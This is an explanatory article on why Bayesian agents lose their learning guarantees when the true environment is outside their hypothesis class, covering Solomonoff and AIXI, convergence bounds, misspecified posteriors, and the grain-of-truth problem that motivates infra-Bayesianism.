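# Non-realizability and the grain-of-truth problem: why Bayesian agents lose their guarantees, and how this motivates infra-Bayesianism

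## Bayesian agents and the assumption that the truth is among their hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its data arise, gives each one a weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict the data well. Statisticians use this method to estimate quantities, game theorists use it to model players who learn about one another, and AI researchers use it to describe how an ideal agent would act in a world it does not yet know.

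The strongest results about Bayesian learners require the process that produces the data to be on the learner's list of hypotheses from the beginning. Non-realizability is the failure of that condition. The grain-of-truth problem arises when several learners interact, because each needs a list that includes the others' behaviour, and that behaviour depends on what is on the others' lists. Some researchers have tried to construct lists rich enough to meet the condition, while infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that dates from 2020, is an attempt to do without it.

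### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a learner watches someone flip a coin and considers two possibilities, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or that it lands heads with probability 0.8. Each possibility is a *hypothesis*, meaning a complete rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given what the learner has seen and done so far. These two rules ignore the past, but a hypothesis may use it, as "heads and tails alternate forever" does. All the hypotheses a learner considers make up its *hypothesis class*. The *prior* is the set of weights the learner gives them before it sees any data, here 0.5 each.

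The coin now lands heads, heads, tails. To update, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to this sequence, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The 0.8 hypothesis assigned the sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 0.2 hypothesis assigned it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Multiplying each by its prior weight of 0.5 gives 0.064 and 0.016, which sum to 0.08. After rescaling, the 0.8 hypothesis has a weight of 0.064 / 0.08 = 0.8 and the 0.2 hypothesis has a weight of 0.2. These revised weights are the *posterior*.

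| Flips so far | Weight on bias 0.2 | Weight on bias 0.8 | Mixture's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The last column comes from the *Bayes mixture*, the single prediction rule that results from averaging the hypotheses with their weights. After three flips it gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, a number that neither hypothesis would give. In symbols, if ν stands for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its prior weight, and x for the data so far, then the mixture ξ and the posterior are

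ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)  and  w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x),

where the sum runs over the whole class.

In this small class, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. That is why the last row of the table repeats the second. Because updating only multiplies and rescales the weights, a hypothesis that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the coin does.

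### From predicting to acting

Unlike a predictor, an agent takes actions that influence what it sees next. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) lays out the usual formal setting, in which the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* maps any history to probabilities over the agent's next action, and an *environment* maps any history and action to probabilities over the next observation and reward. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

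For an agent, a hypothesis is a candidate environment. The agent updates its weights as the coin-watcher does, except that each hypothesis's predictions are conditional on the agent's actions. The actions themselves are not evidence for or against any hypothesis.

The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it as

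V = (1 − γ) × E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where E denotes the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as a reward now. The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. An *optimal* policy has the highest value in the true environment, which the agent usually does not know. A *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest value in the mixture, which the agent can in principle work out from its prior and its history.

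The coin becomes a decision problem if the learner must call heads or tails before each flip and earns 1 for a correct call. After heads, heads, tails, the Bayes-optimal call is heads, with an expected reward of 0.68. Someone who knew the bias would always call the likelier side and earn 0.8 a flip on average. The learner's *regret* is its total shortfall over time against a stated comparator, here the person who knows the bias. If the bias is 0.8, calling heads on the fourth flip adds no regret. If the bias is 0.2, the call has an expected reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8, adding 0.6 to the regret. The posterior gives the second case a probability of 0.2, so the learner's expected regret on this flip is 0.12, the gap between 0.8 and 0.68.

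In this game the learner sees the coin whatever it calls. Suppose a third action gives a certain reward of 0.6 but leaves the coin covered. On the first round, a call has an expected reward of only 0.5. A patient Bayes-optimal agent calls anyway, because seeing the coin a few times will let it earn close to 0.8 a round from then on. Bayes-optimal planning accounts for the value of information without a separate exploration rule, but it calculates that value using the agent's own prior.

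The definition of an environment is deliberately broad. Meulemans and colleagues stress that an environment need not be stationary, so its rules may change over time and depend on the entire history. An environment can therefore include other agents. If we fix the policies of all but one player in a game, the remaining player faces an ordinary environment, even if those policies involve learning and adapting. The same mathematics then covers learning about an opponent and learning about any other environment.

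### The largest version of the design

Ray Solomonoff extended the coin-watcher's method to, roughly, every pattern that a computer program could generate. In his theory of prediction, each hypothesis ν has prior weight 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same prior as the distribution of outputs from a random program, written by flipping coins and run on a universal computer (one that can imitate any other). Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent, AIXI, which takes Solomonoff's mixture as its model of an unknown environment and follows the Bayes-optimal policy for it. AIXI is uncomputable, which Hutter named as its major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic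 Intelligence*, but it serves as a precise standard for unlimited reasoning from an extremely broad prior. Its hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, by successive estimates that never overshoot. Solomonoff's mixture has this property, so it is one of its own hypotheses. The AIXI agent must also find the best action under that mixture and, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, lacks the property, so AIXI's hypotheses do not include a world that contains another AIXI agent.

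The same problem arises for other Bayesian agents. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environment it reasons about. Planning well against every environment in a class tends to take more computation than any single environment in the class does, and expanding the class to include environments that use that much computation makes planning harder too.

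### Realizable, misspecified, grain of truth

A learning problem is *realizable* when the hypothesis class contains the true environment and the prior assigns it positive weight. Otherwise the problem is *non-realizable*, and statisticians call the prior *misspecified*.

Suppose the coin's real bias is 0.6, a value the learner never considered. If 100 flips give 60 heads, heads outnumber tails by 20, so the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.2 reach 4^20, or about a trillion to one. The learner is now almost certain of a false hypothesis, and nothing in its calculations reveals the error, since the two weights still sum to one. Now suppose the learner starts again with 0.6 as a third hypothesis, at a prior weight of one in a thousand. After the same 100 flips, 0.6 is favoured over 0.8 by about seventy to one. A prior that gives the truth any positive weight has a *grain of truth*. The size of that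 weight affects how long learning the truth takes, but a weight of zero makes it impossible.

These definitions fit best when the set of hypotheses is countable. If the learner spreads its prior evenly over every bias between 0 and 1, each exact bias has a weight of zero, yet the learner's estimate still settles on the right one. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, counts such a prior as correctly specified, as do most writers. For a continuum of hypotheses, the prior should instead give weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. The large constructions in this field, including AIXI, use countable sets of hypotheses, so the plain definition is enough for them.

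When the prior does contain a grain of truth, theorems that go back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of what it will see under the policy it follows. However, the designer cannot check that the prior meets this condition, because, as Gelb points out, the true environment is unknown when the designer chooses the prior. The designer also cannot solve the problem by including every conceivable environment and treating them all equally, because the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory show that such an agent cannot learn. Every workable class of environments therefore leaves some possibilities out.

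"Realizable" and "having a grain of truth" are often treated as synonyms, and they are for a single agent in an environment that contains no other agents. The second phrase comes from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used it in 1993 to mean placing positive probability on the other players' actual strategies. Demski and Garrabrant note in their survey that, in ordinary use, realizability is "a technical convenience", whereas a grain of truth is "technically demanding".

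A learning theorist who assumes that the true environment is in the class may be wrong about the world, but the assumption does not usually contradict itself. In a game, each player's class must contain the other player's strategy. If the other player is also Bayesian, that strategy follows from the other player's own class and prior, so each class must contain behaviour that the other class helps to determine. For many natural choices of class, this cannot hold for both players at once, and the assumption is inconsistent. To solve the grain-of-truth problem, as Leike and colleagues define it, one must therefore find a fairly broad class of policies with a special property: if an agent's prior ranges over the class, the agent's own Bayes-optimal policy is also in it. AIXI's class does not meet this condition.

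### The origin of infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses need not include the true environment. Each hypothesis can describe only some features of the world and leave the rest open, because it uses a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian would use a single one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed the theory in August 2020. Appel wrote the first post on the forum LessWrong under the name Diffractor, and the forum's index page for the topic, *Infra-Bayesianism*, dates it to 26 August. Appel says in the post that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while he fleshed out the proof sketches and did the writing. Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for the podcast AXRP the following March and introduced her as a research associate at MIRI who had come to alignment research (the study of how to make AI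 systems pursue the goals their designers intend) after a career in software engineering.

In the first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor motivates the theory with the problem of "prior misspecification / grain-of-truth / nonrealizability". The post presents this as a problem for Bayesianism in general and Bayesian reinforcement learning in particular. Diffractor argues that an environment more complex than the learning algorithm cannot match any hypothesis the algorithm is able to run. A general AI system would face such an environment, since the real world contains the system itself and may contain agents more complex still. Diffractor concludes that the realizable setting is "usually only a toy model", and proposes that theorists ask for good behaviour whenever the environment has some simple property that an agent can exploit, even if the environment as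 a whole is too complex for the agent to model.

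## What the guarantee says when the truth is in the prior

When the prior contains a grain of truth, a Bayesian predictor's total error has an upper bound that depends only on the weight the prior gives to the truth. The proof is a few lines long, and only one of them uses realizability.

### From one inequality to a limit on error

Let μ stand for the true hypothesis and x for any sequence of observations. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms w(ν) ν(x), none of them negative, and one of these terms belongs to μ. Dropping all the others can only lower the sum, so

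ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)  for every x.

This inequality is called *dominance*. In the coin example, the mixture gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.08, which is more than 0.064, half of the 0.128 that the 0.8 hypothesis gives it. This step requires the truth, μ, to be in the class, because otherwise the mixture has no μ term to keep.

To get from dominance to errors, we can score predictions by *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to what then happened loses ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so their log losses add up, and the total over x is ln(1/ξ(x)) for the mixture and ln(1/μ(x)) for the truth. By dominance, the mixture's excess loss is

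ln(1/ξ(x)) − ln(1/μ(x)) = ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Over the three flips the mixture loses 2.53 and the 0.8 hypothesis loses 2.06, so the excess is 0.47. The excess cannot be more than ln 2, or 0.69, even after a million flips.

On a single round the mixture may do better than the truth by luck. On average it cannot. Given the past, its expected excess loss on the next round is

d = Σ μ(a | past) ln( μ(a | past) / ξ(a | past) ),

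where a runs over the possible next observations. This quantity is the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the two predictions agree. If we average the excess loss over the sequences that the truth could produce, the expected sum of d over all rounds is also at most ln(1/w(μ)).

The last step replaces relative entropy with a more familiar measure of error. The *total variation distance* δ between two predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a coin, it is simply the gap between the two probabilities of heads. Pinsker's inequality states that 2δ² ≤ d. On the first flip, for example, the mixture's 0.5 is 0.3 away from the true 0.8, so 2δ² is 0.18, and d is 0.193. Summing over rounds gives

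E[ δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + … ] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ)).

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves this chain of inequalities for any countable class of hypotheses and any finite set of possible observations. The hypotheses need no particular structure, and the source may change its behaviour over time.

### What the numbers mean

If the truth has a prior weight of 1/1024, the expected sum of squared errors is at most 3.47. Each round with an error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such rounds over an infinite future is at most about 347.

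| Prior weight of the truth | Ceiling on excess log loss | Ceiling on expected sum of δ² | Expected rounds with δ ≥ 0.1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 1/1024 | 6.93 | 3.47 | 346 |
| 2^−100 | 69.3 | 34.7 | 3,466 |
| 2^−1,000,000 | 693,147 | 346,574 | 34.7 million |

The bounds on excess loss and bad rounds grow slowly as the truth's prior weight falls. Halving the weight adds 0.69 to the first and about 35 to the second. But in a prior that favours short programs, a truth that needs a million bits to describe can have a weight of around 2^−1,000,000, and the bound on bad rounds is then tens of millions.

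These are averages, and an unlucky run can be worse. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, cite a bound that holds with any chosen probability 1 − p and that they call "essentially unimprovable". The bound is ln(1/w(μ)) + 2 ln(1/p), compared with ln(1/w(μ)) for the average, and it applies to the total over all rounds of a squared-error measure that is never smaller than δ². With a weight of 1/1024 and p = 0.05, the bound is 12.9, so there is at least a 95% chance that the predictor has an error of 0.1 or more in at most 1,292 rounds.

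The guarantee limits the number of bad rounds, but not when they occur. Ray Solomonoff gave the example of a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, then starts to receive questions about linguistics, and its errors jump. The theorem still holds, because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so its prior weight is smaller and the bound on errors is higher.

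A predictor can also use its forecasts to place bets. If the bets do not influence the sequence, as when someone calls coin flips, Hutter shows that the Bayesian's expected number of extra wrong calls, compared with a caller who knows the true probabilities, grows no faster than the square root of that caller's errors. The average number of extra wrong calls per round therefore goes to zero.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

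Solomonoff proved the most general version of this result in 1978, for the mixture over all computer programs. *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2008) restates it for sequences of zeros and ones. If the source's shortest program has K bits, the expected sum of squared differences between the predictor's probability of a 1 and the true probability is at most about ½ K ln 2. This is the same bound as before, with Solomonoff's prior weight of 2^−K. A source with K = 10 has the weight of 1/1024 used above.

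If the source is deterministic, meaning that it can produce only one sequence, the errors shrink faster. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit of K ln 2 on the sum of the unsquared errors. A deterministic source has no log loss of its own, so the mixture's total log loss is at most K ln 2. Each round in which the mixture gives the actual observation a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2 to that total, so there can be at most K such rounds, or ten for a 10-bit source.

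The theorem requires the source's probabilities to be computable. Hutter considers this a very weak assumption, since all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. But no finite computation can evaluate the predictor's infinite sum over programs. Solomonoff notes that anyone who approximates the sum by its largest terms cannot know whether a given term is the largest. K also depends on the choice of universal computer. Solomonoff treats this as an advantage, because a designer can build prior knowledge into the machine and so shorten the descriptions of likely sources, but the designer must already have that knowledge.

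### Merging of opinions

The results so far concern the next observation. Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem covers predictions about the entire infinite future, including events such as "the long-run share of heads will be 0.8". It requires *absolute continuity*, which means that every event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the truth. If this condition holds, the total variation distance between the mixture's and the truth's predictions of the whole future goes to zero with probability one under the truth. Dominance holds for all events as well as for finite sequences, so a grain of truth ensures absolute continuity.

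QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof that tracks the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) as data come in. Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a positive finite number with probability one under the truth. At any moment, the distance between the two predictions equals the average size of the ratio's remaining change, computed under the mixture, divided by twice the ratio's current value. As the ratio converges, the expected remaining change goes to zero, and so does the distance.

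Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than a grain of truth, but it can still fail in simple cases. QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch a coin with a bias of exactly 0.65. Each agent spreads its prior smoothly over all biases, but one starts with an average guess of 0.11 and the other with 0.89. After 600 flips, both agents' probabilities of heads are close to 0.65, and the distance between their predictions of the infinite future has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this agreement. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not, because the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65" has probability one under the true coin but probability zero for each agent. Because of that event, each agent's prediction of the infinite future always stays at the maximum distance of 1 from the prediction of someone who knows the bias.

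*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) shows that an even smaller disagreement can violate the condition. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except two events, and each gives a probability of one in a million to an event that the other considers impossible. Neither forecaster is then absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so the theorem does not apply in either direction. Vovk replaces the condition with a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster, bets at that forecaster's odds and may never go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy under which the two forecasters' predictions converge unless the sceptic's winnings against at least one of them grow without limit. This result does not assume that either forecaster is right.

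Theorems about the infinite future give no rate of convergence. Vovk knows of no version that limits the error after a finite number of observations, whereas the ln(1/w) bound does this for predictions of the next observation.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

The derivation carries over to agents. If we fix the agent's policy, the probability of a history includes the policy's probabilities for its own actions. These are the same under the mixture and under the truth, so they cancel in the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x), and the bound stays at ln(1/w(μ)). But the expectation is over the histories that this policy produces, so the guarantee is only *on-policy*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes in a footnote that the agent may still hold false beliefs about what it would have seen under another policy.

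In the earlier coin game, where a third action pays a certain 0.6 but leaves the coin covered, the theorem can hold even though the agent never learns the coin's bias. An agent that cares only about the current reward takes the 0.6 every round, because a call is worth only 0.5 to it, and so it never sees the coin. Each round it observes exactly what it predicted, so its squared errors sum to zero. But if the bias is 0.8, its probability of heads is wrong by 0.3 forever, and it earns 0.6 a round when it could have earned 0.8, even though the true bias had half of the prior weight throughout. More patient agents can also stop exploring too early, with worse results when a missing hypothesis misleads them.

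### When the truth has zero weight

If w(μ) is zero, dominance becomes ξ(x) ≥ 0, which is true of any predictor, and the ceiling ln(1/w(μ)) becomes infinite. Pinsker's inequality still holds on each round, but the sum of the relative entropies may grow without bound. If the source is uncomputable, Solomonoff's theorem no longer applies. Absolute continuity may fail too. In the worst case, μ assigns probability 1 to an event that ξ assigns probability 0, although no finite sequence can rule the event out, and the distance between their predictions of the future is 1 at every moment.

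Hutter describes two cases in which the truth is outside the class but a bound still holds. In the first, the truth is a weighted average of hypotheses in the class. Suppose someone secretly picks the 0.8 coin with probability 0.9 and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.1, then flips the chosen coin forever. This process is not one of the learner's two hypotheses, but the learner's mixture dominates it with a weight of 0.56, which gives a tighter bound than 0.5. In the second, the total relative entropy between the truth and some hypothesis ν in the class never exceeds a constant c, and the bound becomes ln(1/w(ν)) + c. A coin whose bias is 0.6 for ten flips and 0.8 from then on meets this condition, with c = 1.05. A coin whose bias is always 0.6 does not, because each flip adds 0.105 to the total relative entropy.

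An agent cannot easily detect that it is in this situation. Assuming that the truth is in the class, Lattimore and colleagues construct an upper bound on the predictor's current error that it can calculate from its own data, using how much it expects the next observation to change its weights. Once the learner who faces a coin of bias 0.6 has become almost certain of 0.8, it expects its weights to hardly change, so the calculated bound goes to zero while the actual error goes to 0.2.

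One inequality survives in full. The argument for the excess log loss, up to the point where it takes an average, never uses the fact that μ is true. It works for any hypothesis ν with positive weight:

ln(1/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/ν(x)) + ln(1/w(ν))  for every ν in the class and every x.

Whatever produces the data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis ν in the class by at most ln(1/w(ν)). This bound may not be very useful if the best hypothesis predicts poorly. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the hypothesis that heads has probability 0.8 has a loss of 77.8, and the mixture has a loss of 78.5, which is within the bound. Always assigning heads probability 0.5 gives a loss of only 69.3.

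The inequality also needs ν to have positive weight, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) shows that if the source is in the class, however large the class is, some mixture of countably many members still achieves the best possible worst-case average log loss. If the source may lie outside the class, then for some uncountable classes, one predictor matches every member on average in the long run, while every Bayes mixture falls behind by a constant amount per round on some source. Ryabko therefore advises choosing a class large enough to contain the source, even if no predictor can then bring the worst-case error down to zero.

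## What happens to Bayesian prediction when the truth is missing

When the prior gives the truth no weight, the only remaining guarantee is that the mixture's total log loss is at most that of any hypothesis in the class plus ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. The learner's posterior weights may settle on one wrong hypothesis or swing between several, and a learner with low log loss may still give bad answers to other questions about the data.

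### Settling on the nearest hypothesis

In the earlier example, the learner considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the coin's real bias is 0.6. The weight goes to 0.8 because that hypothesis has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average extra log loss per flip from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true bias. It is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105 for the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.382 for the 0.2 hypothesis. The log odds therefore move towards 0.8 by an average of 0.277 per flip, which adds up to the trillion-to-one odds after 100 flips.

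Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses called the *asymptotic carrier*. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, the carrier consists of the hypotheses supported by the prior that have the smallest divergence from the truth. If the truth is in the class, the carrier contains only the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. They also showed how fast the posterior concentrates, which depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near the best hypotheses.

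The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth may not be the nearest by other measures. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and the learner considers only 0.01 and 0.2. The 0.01 hypothesis has the smaller absolute error, 0.09 against 0.1, but its KL divergence is larger, 0.144 against 0.037, so the learner becomes certain of 0.2. Log loss heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that then happens, and heads come up ten times as often as the 0.01 hypothesis implies.

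How well the nearest hypothesis predicts depends on the hypothesis class. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner that has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and watches the coin strictly alternate between heads and tails. The learner follows *Laplace's rule of succession*, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. This prediction converges to 0.5, the best any fixed bias can do. Predicting 0.5 matches how often heads come up, but it has a log loss of ln 2 on every flip, while the hypothesis "heads and tails alternate" would have none.

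### Two hypotheses equally far from the truth

Now suppose the coin is fair and the learner again considers only 0.2 and 0.8. Both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.223 from the truth, so on average the log odds do not move. But each head still adds ln 4 and each tail subtracts ln 4, so the log odds follow a symmetric random walk, and their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of flips.

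After 100 flips, the average gap between the number of heads and the number of tails is about 8. A gap of 8 gives the learner odds of 4^8, or about 65,000 to 1, in favour of one of two hypotheses that are equally wrong. The gap is at least 10 more than a third of the time, which gives odds of at least a million to one. The odds are 16 to 1 or closer less than a quarter of the time. After 10,000 flips the average gap is 80, which gives odds of about 10^48 to 1.

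This confidence does not last, because a symmetric random walk returns to its starting point infinitely often with probability one. The learner switches forever between being almost certain of 0.8 and almost certain of 0.2, although the periods of certainty tend to get longer. Berk's theorem allows for this because the asymptotic carrier can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges, in any sense, to a fixed distribution over the carrier.

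In this case the data make the learner's predictions worse. The mixture correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5 before the first flip, but 0.798 once heads lead by 4. If 100 flips contain 54 heads, its total log loss is 86.8, compared with 69.3 for always predicting 0.5. The predictions are also badly *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often events happen. When the learner gives heads a probability close to 0.8, heads come up half the time.

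A small bias in the coin breaks the tie, but the learner may still take a long time to find the better hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this example to compare the speed of learning with and without the truth in the class. After 50 flips of a coin with bias 0.6, the 0.2 hypothesis still has about a one in ten chance of fitting the flips at least as well as the 0.8 hypothesis. If the real bias is 0.8, that chance is about two in a million. Adding every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 to the class solves the problem in this example. In larger classes, many wrong hypotheses each have a chance of being ahead by luck, and adding the hypotheses between them does not always help.

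### When no hypothesis stays the nearest

A learner that uses Laplace's rule considers every possible coin bias, but its predictions can still fail to converge. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Laplace's probability of heads | Next block |
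|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.400 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads |

From the third block onwards, the learner ends each block giving a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that never occurs in the next block. After 31 flips, it takes 11 tails in a row before the learner stops considering heads more likely. In the following block, it takes 21 heads before the learner stops considering tails more likely. These stretches of wrong predictions roughly double in length with each block.

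It is convenient here to measure log loss in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so that a prediction of 0.5 costs one bit. Laplace's rule gives any particular sequence of n flips with h heads a probability of

1 / ( (n + 1) × C(n, h) ),

where C(n, h) is the number of sequences of n flips that have h heads. For 21 heads in 31 flips, C is 44,352,165, so the total loss is 30.4 bits. The best fixed bias in hindsight, 21/31, loses 28.1 bits. Always predicting 0.5 loses 31 bits, and the true rule would lose nothing.

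The learner does well compared with its own class. The formula implies that its excess loss over the best fixed bias is never more than log₂(n + 1) bits. For 31 flips that limit is 5 bits, and the actual excess is only 2.3. But the best fixed bias is hardly better than guessing. If the learner had given the doubling rule a prior weight of 1/1024, its total loss would never have exceeded 10 bits, however long the sequence continued.

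The best-fitting bias also keeps changing. It is close to 2/3 after 31 flips, 1/3 after 63 and close to 2/3 again after 127. The flips are not independent draws from one distribution, so the versions of Berk's theorem for independent data do not apply.

### What a source must be like for the weights to settle

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves that the posterior can also converge for data with complicated dependence over time, even if every hypothesis is false. The main requirement is that each hypothesis's extra log loss per observation, compared with the truth, approaches a fixed number, called its *divergence rate*. The doubling blocks violate this requirement because the average loss of the 0.8 hypothesis swings between about 1.0 and 1.7 bits per flip forever.

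The requirement typically holds when the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is *stationary* if its probabilities do not depend on when observation starts. It is *ergodic* if long-run averages are the same in every run. A process that picks a coin with heads probability 0.2 or 0.8 at the start and then flips it forever is stationary but not ergodic, because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked.

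The prior must also not give too much weight to hypotheses whose average loss takes a long time to settle. Shalizi illustrates the danger with hypotheses of the form "the sequence so far will repeat forever". Each one soon fails, but a class that contains all of them always contains one that fits the past perfectly. If the prior gives these hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the posterior at every moment, although the one with the most weight keeps changing.

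If all the conditions hold, the learner's weight concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rate. In the long run, the squared total variation distance between the learner's next prediction and the true probabilities is at most four times that rate. This bound can be loose: for the 0.6 coin and the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, it allows an error of up to 0.65, while the actual error approaches 0.2. The bound is most informative when the class contains hypotheses that are false but come arbitrarily close to the truth.

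Shalizi's main example is of this type. The source, called the *even process*, produces zeros and ones, and its ones always come in blocks of even length. The learner's hypotheses are all the rules that predict the next digit from the last k digits, for any finite k. None is correct, because the next digit depends on whether the current run of ones has odd or even length, and the last k digits don't show this when the run is longer than k. Each rule therefore has a divergence rate above zero, but the lowest rate for each k approaches zero as k grows. With a suitable prior, the learner moves to rules with longer and longer memories, and its prediction error goes to zero even though all its hypotheses are false.

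Under the same techniques, no condition on the prior alone guarantees convergence, because the prior has to suit the source. A designer who does not know the source therefore cannot check the conditions in advance. Diffractor calls Shalizi's theorem the best non-realizable result that infra-Bayesianism's founders came across for passive Bayesian inference (learning by watching without acting), and notes that it relies on ergodicity.

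### Falling behind one's own class

In the doubling-blocks example, the learner at least kept up with the best hypothesis in its class. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs a class for which no Bayes mixture keeps up on every source. For each mixture, there is a source on which its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Yet a single predictor that isn't a Bayes mixture has average regret per round that goes to zero on every source.

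The class contains one expert for each infinite sequence of zeros and ones in which ones make up one third of the digits in the long run. Each expert predicts a one with probability 1/3 as long as the data match its sequence, and after the first mismatch it predicts a third symbol, 2, forever. On its own sequence, each expert loses an average of 0.918 bits per digit. A coin with bias 1/3 has the same average loss on all of these sequences. Ryabko mixes this coin with two other simple predictors, which handle any other data, and the result keeps up with the best expert on every source.

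A Bayesian learner can only predict with weighted averages of the experts. After T digits, the only experts that give the data a positive probability are those whose sequences begin with exactly those digits. There are roughly 2^(0.918 T) typical beginnings, so a prior spread over them gives each a weight of about 2^(−0.918 T). The matching experts also assign the data a probability of about 2^(−0.918 T), and the mixture's probability for the data is the product of the two. The learner therefore loses about 1.84 bits per digit, which is worse than the 1.58 bits it would lose by giving each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3. A different prior can reduce the loss on some sequences, but Ryabko proves that the average loss over the typical sequences stays at least this high.

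This is consistent with the ln(1/w) bound. The class has uncountably many experts, so any prior gives most of them a weight of zero, and for those the bound is infinite. In a countable class, the learner can give the k-th hypothesis a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), and its regret against that hypothesis then never exceeds ln(k(k + 1)).

Ryabko designed this class to make mixtures fail, and there is no known test for which uncountable classes behave this way. Mixtures fail here because each expert already gives its own sequence so little probability that any further penalty makes the prediction fail. Any method that combines the experts by penalising each of them, Bayesian or not, will fail for the same reason. Ryabko argues that this includes methods based on minimum description length, which choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest encoding of the data. The plain coin succeeds because it is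 not a combination of the experts.

### Good log loss, bad estimates

A low log loss does not guarantee that a Bayesian learner will give good estimates of the quantities people often want, such as an average or the effect of one variable on another. *Embedded Agency*, a survey by Demski and Garrabrant, lists bad estimates of statistics such as the mean, poor calibration, and endless oscillation as possible results of non-realizability. Grünwald and van Ommen found bad estimates in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

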